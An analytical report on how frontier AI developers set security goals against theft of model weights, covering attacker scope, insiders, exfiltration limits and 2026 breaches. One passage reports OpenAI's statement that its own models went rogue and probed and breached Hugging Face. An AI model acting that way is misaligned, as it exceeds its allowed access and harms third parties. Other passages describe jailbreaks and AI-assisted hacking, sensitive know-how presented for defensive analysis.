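A thief can go on training a stolen model and give it better tools. The 2024 policy was meant to allow for this through tests of models with realistic enhancements and forecasts of how much they would improve before the next round of tests. But if the next round reveals a problem, the developer can tighten security only on its own copy. A stolen model that was just short of a threshold at the time of the theft may cross it in the thief's hands. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into testing them, and concludes that its tests should be conservative.

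A safety margin is the obvious remedy, but nobody knows how large it should be. Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer from its testing rules in 2024, saying the science wasn't mature enough to set its size precisely.

Thieves can also pass on the models they steal. A state could give a copy to an ally, a gang could sell one, and an activist could put the files online. So even if novices are poor thieves, they could still get a model that someone else stole.

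Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose novices have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing a model directly. A state that the developer has left out of scope has a 1 in 20 chance of stealing it, and one in ten of the copies that states steal eventually reaches the public. The chance that novices get the model through the state is then 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 200, five times their chance of stealing it directly. A security goal that stopped only direct theft by novices would remove about a sixth of the risk that they get the model.

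Anthropic gave a partial answer when it explained why its May 2025 standard excluded sophisticated insiders. The danger it was considering would arise only if many people had a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights didn't significantly change the risk.

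A jailbreak is easier to share than terabytes of weights, but a developer can fix a jailbreak and can't recall weights once they are on the internet. Limiting theft to a few employees doesn't help much, because any one of them could publish the model. A developer that takes this risk seriously has to consider everyone who could steal the model and might pass it on, as well as everyone who would gain from using it. That makes the list of attackers much longer, and the developer then has to shorten it mainly on grounds of proportionality.

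### Other ways to choose a goal

A developer could begin with the value of the model and the attackers known to want it. Ro Khanna's letter about the American lead in AI follows this reasoning, since his concern did not depend on weapons. Anthropic (2026) reasons similarly about its long-term security research, which it began because it may one day be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers". This approach includes the states that the uplift argument leaves out. But almost everyone would like a free frontier model, so the approach gives a developer little help in deciding which attackers to exclude. A list of known attackers also omits those whom nobody has caught.

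A fixed minimum for every frontier model would avoid these estimates. METR's template comes close, requiring SL3 before a company develops any model that reaches its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or AI research. According to the template, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all taken precautions by August 2025 in case their models had reached the biological threshold. In practice, then, most frontier developers would need SL3. METR offers the template as an example, not necessarily as its own view, and warns that the listed measures may not be sufficient.

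A minimum standard is simple, and a company under commercial pressure would find it harder to justify doing less. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the aims of such policies, describes the hope that voluntary practices would become a "floor" for regulation if governments grew concerned enough. But companies might treat the floor as all they have to do, even when a model would give a state dangerous uplift.

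Developers can also aim to match their rivals' security. This makes some sense, because a thief who finds one company well defended can target a rival with an equivalent model. Google DeepMind may judge its security adequate if it equals or exceeds what others apply to similar models, but this standard is low if security across the industry is poor.

Anthropic instead matches competitors to raise its own standards. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay its own development until it can. If a single competitor has a significantly better measure that could be copied at similar cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to do so but not necessarily a delay. Matching competitors depends on knowing what they do, but Anthropic removes details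 from its public security plans to avoid helping attackers, and other companies have the same reason to withhold theirs.

A developer could combine these methods by adopting a fixed minimum, using uplift to decide when a model needs more protection, and then checking whether it has overlooked any attacker who obviously wants the model.

### Planning for capabilities that don't exist yet

The EU Code asks developers to consider a model's expected capabilities as well as its current ones, mostly because capabilities can advance faster than security. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing some programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes to reliably completing some that take about half an hour. Security against strong attackers takes longer to improve, as RAND's five-year estimate for the most capable attackers suggests. The weeks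 between a worrying test result and a release are too short to vet a thousand employees, build a guarded data centre and replace its hardware.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets from Anthropic (2026), shows the problem in practice. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also postponed the deadline for the first phase of its research on them from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. By 19 October it had built prototype environments and was measuring how much they slowed work, but it had not focused on the accompanying physical security.

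The same plan sets July 2027 as the target for a broad hardening of the company's systems. Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But if it keeps to the published dates, the main security improvement could come months after the capability that makes it most necessary.

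The dates in the illustrative timeline below are invented, and so is the assumption that defences against a state take two years to put in place.

| Date | A developer that waits for the threshold | A developer that plans for expected capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Tests find no capability that would help a state, so the goal covers only criminals and insiders | Tests find the same, but the developer expects to cross the threshold in mid-2028; it adds state attackers to its goal and starts work |
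| January 2028 | No work has begun | Vetting is complete for the staff closest to the weights, and a new data centre is half built |
| July 2028 | A new model crosses the threshold; the developer adds state attackers and starts work | A new model crosses the threshold, and the defences need six more months |
| January 2029 | The work has 18 months to go | The defences are ready |
| July 2030 | The defences are ready | The defences have been in place for 18 months |

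If the defences take 24 months to build, a developer with no warning is exposed for all 24, and one with 18 months' warning is exposed for six. During that period the developer has to stop training, delete the model or accept the risk. Withholding the model from customers doesn't remove the exposure, because a thief can copy weights that the company has never released. METR's template therefore requires the defences to be in place before a company *develops* a model that reaches a threshold. The template also calls for at least one threshold beyond what current models can do, and an estimate of when the developer will reach it.

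Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may cross the real threshold before its next full assessment. It also says that it may wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose specific security measures, based on the threats at that time. Waiting is sensible for measures that engineers can switch on quickly, but it won't work for measures that take a long time to put in place, such as a new building.

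If the capability arrives years later than forecast, a developer that planned ahead will have spent a lot of money and slowed its researchers for little benefit. It can limit these losses by starting early on what takes longest, such as sites, hardware and vetting, and leaving stricter access rules until the threshold is near.

### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that lets anyone download a model can't protect the weights from theft after release, so the uplift argument applies to the decision to publish. The developer has to ask whether anyone at all would gain dangerous uplift, because publication gives novices and states access at the same time. METR's template rules out open release for a model that reaches the template's biological threshold. Google DeepMind leaves more room for judgement and accepts open release if the benefits outweigh the risks.

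A developer that plans to publish its model's weights still needs a security goal for the period before release. It may decide not to publish after all, and an early version may lack the safety training of the final one. It may also want to keep its training methods secret even if it publishes the weights. Sabotage is a particular worry, since an attacker who tampers with the model before publication affects everyone who downloads it, and the developer can't correct the downloaded copies.

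Open releases also affect which attackers a model with private weights must withstand. METR's template, which draws on the EU Code, drops its security requirements for a model that is inferior to one already available for download, so a closed model can become exempt as open models improve.

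## Which outside attackers short of a state are covered?

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, the May 2025 standard described earlier, has the most explicit public list of attackers. The company first applied it to Claude Opus 4 and replaced the policy containing it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the full wording and describes what the company did to meet the standard.

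### The ASL-3 list

ASL-2, the level below, called for security that could "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", who take whatever is easy to steal. ASL-3 adds attackers who plan and persist: political hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It also covers employees without access to the weights, but Anthropic widened its exclusion of other insiders the same month.

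The outsiders out of scope are state programmes that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop novel attack chains using zero-days. An attack chain is the series of steps an intruder takes from a first foothold to the weights, and a novel one combines steps in a way defenders haven't seen before.

Anthropic justifies both exclusions by saying that these attackers would gain too little from the model. That reason is less convincing for the ten non-state groups than for states, because people who can string zero-days together may know nothing about growing a pathogen. They could hire specialists or rely on their backer's. But Anthropic singled out these groups for their hacking skill, so it may also have doubted that it could stop them.

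### Where the line runs

Whether a state-sponsored attack is covered depends on two conditions: whether the attackers chose Anthropic in particular and whether their methods are new. The standard is worded as if the two always went together, although an attack can meet one without the other.

| State-sponsored attack | Familiar methods | Novel attack chain |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at many organisations | In scope | Unclear: the attack is broad, but its methods are new |
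| Aimed at Anthropic | Out of scope on a literal reading | Out of scope |

If a state sends an ordinary phishing email to one Anthropic researcher, it has targeted the company, so on a literal reading the attack is out of scope, although any decent defence ought to stop it. Broad attacks by states are also common enough to matter. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Amazon had linked a North Korean group to a surge of attacks through open-source software packages. A poisoned package can reach anyone who installs it, so the attackers don't have to pick a target.

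A non-state group is out of scope only if it has *both* a state's resources or backing and the skill to build new attack chains with zero-days, so a small gang that gets hold of a zero-day is still in scope. Elsewhere in its report, though, Anthropic summarises the exclusion as "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors", the industry's term for skilled intruders who can stay hidden in a network for a long time. Under that wording, a small gang with enough skill might also be out of scope.

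This ambiguity matters more now that AI can supply some of the skill. In late July 2026, three researchers from the company Hacktron broke into accounts at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to find flaws in Discourse, the outside software behind OpenAI's community forum, but couldn't get the model to exploit them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the next day the team could get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees whose accounts had links to internal email. The job took less than three days, and one researcher estimated it would have taken him two to three months without Claude.

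The three were friendly hackers looking for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws. They were veterans who had hacked Apple and Google, and getting into user accounts falls far short of copying weights. Still, a team of three without state backing built a working attack from newly found flaws in a few days. If criminals can do the same, many more than ten groups will have the skill that Anthropic treated as rare. Most of them won't have a state's resources, so the policy's own wording covers them, and its goal becomes harder to meet without having been changed.

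### What Anthropic activated in May 2025

Because the activation was a precaution, Anthropic kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 didn't need the stronger protection. It also wanted to start early to find and fix problems before the protections became necessary.

The company claimed more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It had considered six ways in which an attack might progress:

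- taking over employees' devices;
- tampering with software or services that the company relies on;
- breaking into offices or coercing staff;
- attacking cloud systems;
- turning limited access into wider access;
- copying the data out.

Some of the new controls match these closely. Company laptops run only approved programs, which blocks simpler malware. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access, so a thief who takes over one employee's account can't reach the weights with that account alone. About 5.2% of staff worked on security or closely related jobs, just within the standard's expected range of 5–10%.

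Anthropic was more careful about claiming that all this met the goal. In the report's section on misuse by customers, it wrote that it believed its measures made it robust to persistent misuse, as the standard required. The security section has no equivalent sentence and matches the company's measures to each of the standard's criteria. The company added that it was not declaring "total assurance" against the threats it had considered.

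It also listed unfinished work. The limits on outgoing data were "preliminary", and the company still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. It planned to bring in outside experts more often for audits and simulated attacks. In its announcement, Anthropic promised further work against more sophisticated insiders. The exceptions are probably the most worrying, because outsiders can't tell how many there were or whether any affected machines that could reach the weights.

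### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic considered most of its controls standard good practice but described the limits on outgoing data as more experimental. These limits make copying the weights slow and easy to notice, so the developer may have time to block a theft in progress.

An attacker could copy out a terabyte of weights in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need about eleven and a half days at one megabyte a second. The rates in the table are invented, and the second row shows a much smaller asset for comparison.

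| Data | At 100 MB per second | At 10 MB per second | At 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of model weights | 2 hours 47 minutes | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| 5 gigabytes of source code | 50 seconds | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |

At the fastest rate, a thief who started at midnight would finish before staff arrived in the morning. At the slowest, a security team that reviews its alerts once a day would catch the thief with about 86 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the file. A model missing nine-tenths of its weights doesn't work. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that theft becomes very difficult even for an intruder who already controls much of its systems. That would also help against out-of-scope attackers, because they would have to copy the same amount of data.

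The limit has to apply to all the exits together. If a network has ten exits, each limited to one megabyte a second, a thief who uses them all needs 28 hours instead of eleven and a half days. Thieves can also shrink the file, for instance by storing each number less precisely. The developer also has to let some data out to answer customers. If a token takes up about four bytes, one megabyte a second is enough for roughly 250,000 tokens a second. A large service may need a higher limit, and a patient thief can hide the theft in its normal traffic. Even an eleven-day delay helps only if someone is monitoring what leaves the network.

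Some thefts don't involve the network, such as when someone carries out a storage device. Others involve too little data for the limit to matter, as the row for source code shows. An intruder can also use a model on the developer's own servers without copying it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that looks for unprotected AI models on the internet and uses them to plan break-ins, while the owner pays for the computing power. The security company Symantec captured the tool's instructions with a decoy server. The tool targeted carelessly exposed servers, not frontier developers' internal systems, but an intruder at a frontier developer could do the same, and the only data to leave would be ordinary text.

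### Intrusions at AI developers in 2026

Several of the documented cases involve TeamPCP, a group that hides malicious code in open-source packages and steals passwords and access keys from whoever installs them. In May 2026 it put such code in packages from TanStack, a collection of free tools for building user interfaces.

The malware reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers got into some internal code repositories and took a limited number of credentials. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an OpenAI app is genuine, so the company replaced the certificates and had Mac users update their apps. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. OpenAI had been rolling out settings that would have blocked the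 poisoned package, but the two devices didn't have them yet.

ASL-3 doesn't bind OpenAI, but a criminal group like TeamPCP would be among the attackers it requires defences to stop. By that standard, the attack partly succeeded, but it didn't breach the security goal because nobody took any model weights.

The same campaign did more harm to the French developer Mistral. TeamPCP claimed to have about 450 of Mistral's code repositories, totalling 5 gigabytes and including code for training, adapting and running models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group asked for $25,000 and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. Mistral confirmed that attackers had got into a code management system, but said they hadn't reached its core repositories, customer data or research environments. In September 2026 it denied a second breach, and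 *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) notes that the code then on sale looked a lot like the material from May.

ASL-3 would put these attackers in scope too, but its goal concerns only weights, so it doesn't cover the loss of source code. Its list of attackers includes corporate espionage teams, but this misses a rival that buys stolen code from criminals instead of attacking the developer itself. Almost any AI company could afford the $25,000 price in this sale.

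The attackers also slipped malicious code into the packages that Mistral's customers install. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that the infected versions were available for 188 minutes on npm, a major source of such packages. It adds that the campaign's infected packages carried valid certificates under SLSA, a framework for proving where software came from. Anthropic had planned in 2024 to require this kind of proof for packages, and it used SLSA in its ASL-3 defences alongside scanning and other checks. Those additional checks are necessary because an infected package can carry a valid certificate. One of OpenAI's new settings makes machines wait before they install a newly published package, and a one-day wait would have avoided Mistral's infected npm versions.

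In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces this to TeamPCP, which had compromised the open-source tool LiteLLM. Another group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. The leaked data helped the outsiders guess where Anthropic kept Mythos online.

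The outsiders also had help from someone with legitimate access. They belonged to a private Discord channel and used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. They got in on the day Anthropic announced Mythos and reportedly used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic told reporters it had no evidence of access beyond a vendor's environment, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*.

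Curious hobbyists are about the weakest attackers a frontier developer faces, and even ASL-2 was meant to stop most opportunists. But ASL-2 and ASL-3 both concerned theft of the weights, and no report suggests that the group copied any. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy had also replaced the ASL-3 text by then. The group still got to use a restricted model, which is what many thieves would want from one. A limit on outgoing data at Anthropic could not have helped, because the useful information leaked from Mercor and the group used the model without moving it.

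### When nobody knows who the attacker is

Two intrusions at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 show that an attack may reveal little about who is behind it. On 31 March, an OpenAI system for signing Mac apps downloaded a poisoned version of Axios, a widely used software library. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) attributes the Axios attack to a North Korean group. About six weeks later, TeamPCP carried out the TanStack attack, apparently without the state backing that the North Korean group had. In both cases, malicious code arrived inside software that OpenAI trusted, and the company had to replace its signing certificates.

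An attack's methods also don't settle whether it is in scope. TanStack said that the attackers had used its own publishing system to steal the token needed to release packages, and called this "a sophisticated approach that we hadn't anticipated". The attack was novel, but it spread to anyone who installed the packages. If a state had carried it out, it would have been unclear whether ASL-3 covered it.

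Identifying suspected members of TeamPCP took months. In late August 2026, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and charged them over their alleged membership of the group. Private researchers had traced one suspect through leaked passwords and a decade-old gaming profile (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*). Even after the arrests, people disagreed about what kind of group it was. The police called it a "highly organised syndicate" (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The security researcher Charlie Eriksen thought it was not a state actor, an organised cybercrime group or a purely ideological one, and not especially sophisticated. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes him as saying that its strength was quickly using techniques that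 others had published.

The attacker may be an AI model rather than a person. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for a breach that the AI platform Hugging Face had already disclosed (Palmer, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* adds that an outside researcher later found signs of probing from as early as May.

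Attackers also share tools and access. TeamPCP made its malware freely available and announced a contest with a $1,000 prize for using it, so finding that malware on a server doesn't identify who put it there. Lapsus$ got into Mercor through TeamPCP's work. Similarly, a criminal gang could break into a developer and sell the access to a state, which would move the intrusion out of scope.

During an intrusion, a security team has to treat every attacker as one it must stop. The list of covered attackers is useful beforehand, when the developer decides what to build, and afterwards, when others judge whether it met its goal. A developer that has lost its weights has a reason to blame a state, because losing them to a state that targeted it would not count as missing the goal. An outside investigator, like the firm OpenAI hired after the TanStack attack, could make that judgement more credible,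 though the developer would still be paying for the investigation.

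## Who counts as an insider, and can an AI model be one?

A developer can't lock out the engineers who build its models, as it can try to do with strangers, so it has to limit what each engineer can do. It also has to state in its security goal which insiders those limits are meant to stop.

### Access, motive and employer

Most employees of a frontier developer, such as recruiters and accountants, don't need access to the model weights. Some engineers can request access for a particular task, and a few may have standing access, which lets them reach the weights at any time. An accountant who wants to steal the weights must first find a way to reach them, much as an outside hacker must, though she has a badge, a company laptop and colleagues who trust her. An engineer with standing access only has to get the files out unnoticed.

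Insiders also differ in why they cause harm, which affects what a developer can do about them.

| Motive | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | An engineer leaves a password in a public file | Training, and systems in which one mistake exposes little |
| Self-interested | A programmer copies code to start a company | Monitoring of large or unusual copying |
| Ideological | A researcher publishes the weights because he thinks everyone should have them | Limits on access, since he may give no warning |
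| Coerced | A foreign government threatens an engineer's relatives | A safe way to report the threat |
| Planted | An intelligence service gets its own candidate hired | Vetting, and strict division of secrets between teams |

People can move from one row to another. An engineer who copies files to start a company may later offer them to a government, and a government can threaten someone who first cooperated for money.

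Some insiders work for other organisations. In April 2026, hobbyists used a contractor's credentials to access Claude Mythos without permission. Cloud providers' technicians maintain the machines that hold the weights. Developers also invite outside evaluators to test their models for dangerous abilities, and some of those tests require extensive access.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British defence institute RUSI, divides evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its answers, and so has no weights to copy. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and the training data, so an evaluator who has it may be as dangerous as a senior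 engineer. The risks the report lists include theft of the model, accidental leaks, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work is over.

They also say that when developers restrict access out of concern for security, evaluators lack the information they need to assess the model properly. A developer that treats every outsider with access as a likely thief will have fewer people able to check its claims.

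### The May 2025 change to Anthropic's policy

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard must protect against. Until then, its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

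The policy classed insiders as basic or sophisticated according to their access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. A basic insider had neither lasting nor temporary access, so even a gifted hacker in the accounts department would count as basic.

| Insider | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
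|---|---|---|
| Has no access to the systems and acts alone | In scope | In scope |
| Has access or can request it, and acts alone | Not explicitly excluded | Out of scope |
| Works for a state, without great sophistication | Not explicitly excluded | Out of scope |
| Works for a state and is highly sophisticated | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Anthropic called this a "minor revision" because it amended a single footnote, but the change meant that Anthropic's defences no longer had to withstand the employees who were best placed to steal the model.

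The company reasoned that too few employees could steal the weights to significantly change the risk. An Anthropic employee later added in an online discussion that the company already had its own reasons to keep this group small and vetted. He was mainly concerned about lone terrorists and small groups, and thought security against most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that threat.

This is a fair argument about engineers who act alone, since few of them are likely to be terrorists. It doesn't explain why the policy should exclude a receptionist bribed by a foreign government, because a state can try to recruit anyone on the staff. To justify that exclusion, Anthropic has to rely on its other argument, that states would gain too little from the model. The footnote was at least consistent with the main text of version 2.2, which excluded state programmes that used insiders to target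 the company.

Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, found the timing suspicious. One suggested that Anthropic might have been failing to meet its own policy before it weakened the requirement. No public evidence settles this. The timing fits either explanation, since a company should correct a badly worded promise before it takes effect, and a company that couldn't keep its promise would change it then too. The critic also thought that protection against insiders mattered more for models that could automate AI research, which the same standard could cover. He added, though, that other companies had made weaker commitments.

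### Are cloud providers' staff insiders?

The new footnote didn't specify which company an insider had to work for. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's weights can be no more secure than the companies whose computers store them. The ASL-3 list included corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations, and Google builds competing models. If an executive at one of them approved a theft, that company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought Anthropic probably couldn't stop such a team and was therefore probably breaking its policy.

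The Anthropic employee replied that the May update had put this attack out of scope. He counted people at a cloud provider as insiders if they had the relevant access, and pointed to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support this reading. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic, and that the standard's list of attackers referred to "internal employees". He estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and other readers had expected 50 to 100.

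The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He then explained that he meant people with permission to access the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". This difference determines whether most cloud staff are in scope, because a technician may be able to touch a server without having permission to read anything on it.

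| Who is a sophisticated insider? | Where that leaves a cloud technician who can reach the servers but has no permission to access the weights |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own people with access to the systems | An outsider, and in scope if working for a corporate espionage team |
| Anyone with access to the systems, whoever employs them | A sophisticated insider, and out of scope |
| Anyone with permission to access the weights, whoever employs them | Not a sophisticated insider, and so in scope unless another exclusion applies |

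Habryka pointed out that the employee's explanation put these technicians back in scope, so Anthropic had to be able to stop them. Another participant argued that it could. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff, however senior, can reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist physical attacks, which he took to mean that data centres couldn't yet resist them.

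The NCC Group review is good evidence about a lone technician but weaker evidence about a theft that the cloud provider's executives support, because those executives control the people who design, install and repair the machines.

Nobody in the discussion thought such a theft was likely. One participant said it would be a felony that could send executives to prison and permanently damage their company. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also thought Anthropic's security promises had been unrealistically ambitious from the start. He objected that Anthropic had promised to stop corporate spies without making clear that the promise excluded the spies with the best access.

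The employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic then replaced the whole standard in February 2026. The question still matters for any goal that defines insiders by their access, because each person given access is one more person the developer doesn't promise to stop. A developer could avoid the problem by listing cloud staff separately and saying whether the goal covers them.

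### The theft of Google's supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is probably the best-documented case of an insider stealing from a frontier developer. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year.

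Google had many of the usual defences. It restricted sensitive files to people whose work required them, logged file transfers, and checked employees' login locations against the doors they had opened. It also limited network access for staff who travelled to China. Ding was authorised to see much of what he took. He copied the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved the notes as new documents before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it seem he was there. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the colleague was an intern.

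Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the 500 or more files he had already taken. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Google searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. By then, Ding had resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing.

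Google's records contained evidence of the theft, but the company found it only after learning about Ding's other job, more than 19 months after the first upload. Monitoring is much less useful if nobody examines the records until something else raises suspicion.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what Ding took: the designs of Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and the design of a custom networking card. As far as the charges show, he didn't take any model weights, so a security goal that covers only weights would not cover this theft.

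In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence of that intent or knowledge but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

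On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 to cover Google's losses and spend two years under supervision after his release, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but the judge went above it because he thought it didn't fully reflect how serious the theft was.

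The judge's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In his August ruling he described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen".

These rulings show how hard it would be to apply any security goal that excludes state-compromised insiders. Prosecutors said Ding had intended to help two organisations controlled by the Chinese government, and in late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme. The jury concluded that he had acted for China's benefit, but the judge concluded that the evidence couldn't prove this for the months in which he took the files. To know whether a theft was in scope, a developer would have to decide the same question with less evidence than the court had and a strong interest in the answer.

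### xAI's case against a former engineer

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, for trade secret theft, breach of contract, unlawful data access and fraud, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). The company said he had taken secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI. He had sold about $7 million of xAI shares and resigned three days later. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that, when confronted, he admitted in writing that he had stolen secrets and tried to hide the theft.

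A judge issued a temporary restraining order against Li in September. By then he was accused of taking xAI's "entire code base", and his lawyer worried that complying with parts of the order could incriminate him in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026, and heise online's *No plausible claim* quotes her view that xAI might have claims against a couple of former employees but had made no plausible one against their new employer. xAI tried again, and Lin dismissed the case a second time on 15 June. She found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). OpenAI had asked Li about his work, and Lin wrote that treating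 such questions as inducement could make employers liable whenever they ask about a candidate's past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Neither ruling decided whether Li stole anything. If xAI's account of him is right, he doesn't closely match any of the usual categories of attacker. A corporate espionage team works for a rival, but the court found no good evidence that OpenAI had sent or encouraged Li. An employee who hopes stolen code will make him more attractive to a rival can do the same damage without the rival's involvement.

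### What the main controls cost

Vetting, the main defence against planted employees, means checking people's history, finances and connections before giving them access. It would have done little against Ding, who began stealing three years after Google hired him, as Reuters notes. A developer could repeat the checks every year or two, but that would cost more, and employees might resent being asked again about their debts and relatives. Companies also can't search intelligence files, so a well-prepared spy may pass.

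In October 2024, Anthropic planned to combine two-person approval for access to the weights with mandatory review of code changes, so that nobody would keep powerful access permanently. A thief would then need an accomplice or have to deceive someone, which may not be very hard. The person who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it was a harmless favour, and an engineer who approves 20 routine requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully. Waiting for approval also delays work. This is usually a nuisance, but it becomes a serious problem when a service fails at night and the only colleague who can approve the repair is asleep.

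Giving fewer people access reduces the risk from insiders whatever their motive, and also the risk from carelessness. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 2,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. With 400 such people, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% a year, and with 40 it is about 2%. The real probabilities are unknown, but when each person's chance is small, cutting the group to a tenth cuts the total risk to nearly a tenth.

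This reduction also slows researchers down. They use the weights constantly to run and study the model, so Anthropic planned tools that would let them do this without accessing the files directly. Someone has to build those tools, and the tools may not support a researcher's unusual idea. The 40 people who keep their access also become more important targets, because a foreign intelligence service now knows whom to approach.

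Monitoring can catch people who pass the vetting and have authorised access. Anthropic's 2024 plans included automatic alerts when someone accesses critical files, as well as fake model weights that no honest employee has a reason to open. These decoys cause few false alarms, but general monitoring causes many because thieves are so rare. In a company of 3,000 people with three thieves, a system that flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest employees will flag two or three thieves and about 30 honest people. More than nine in ten investigations would therefore be of honest people.

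### Privacy, nationality and whistleblowing

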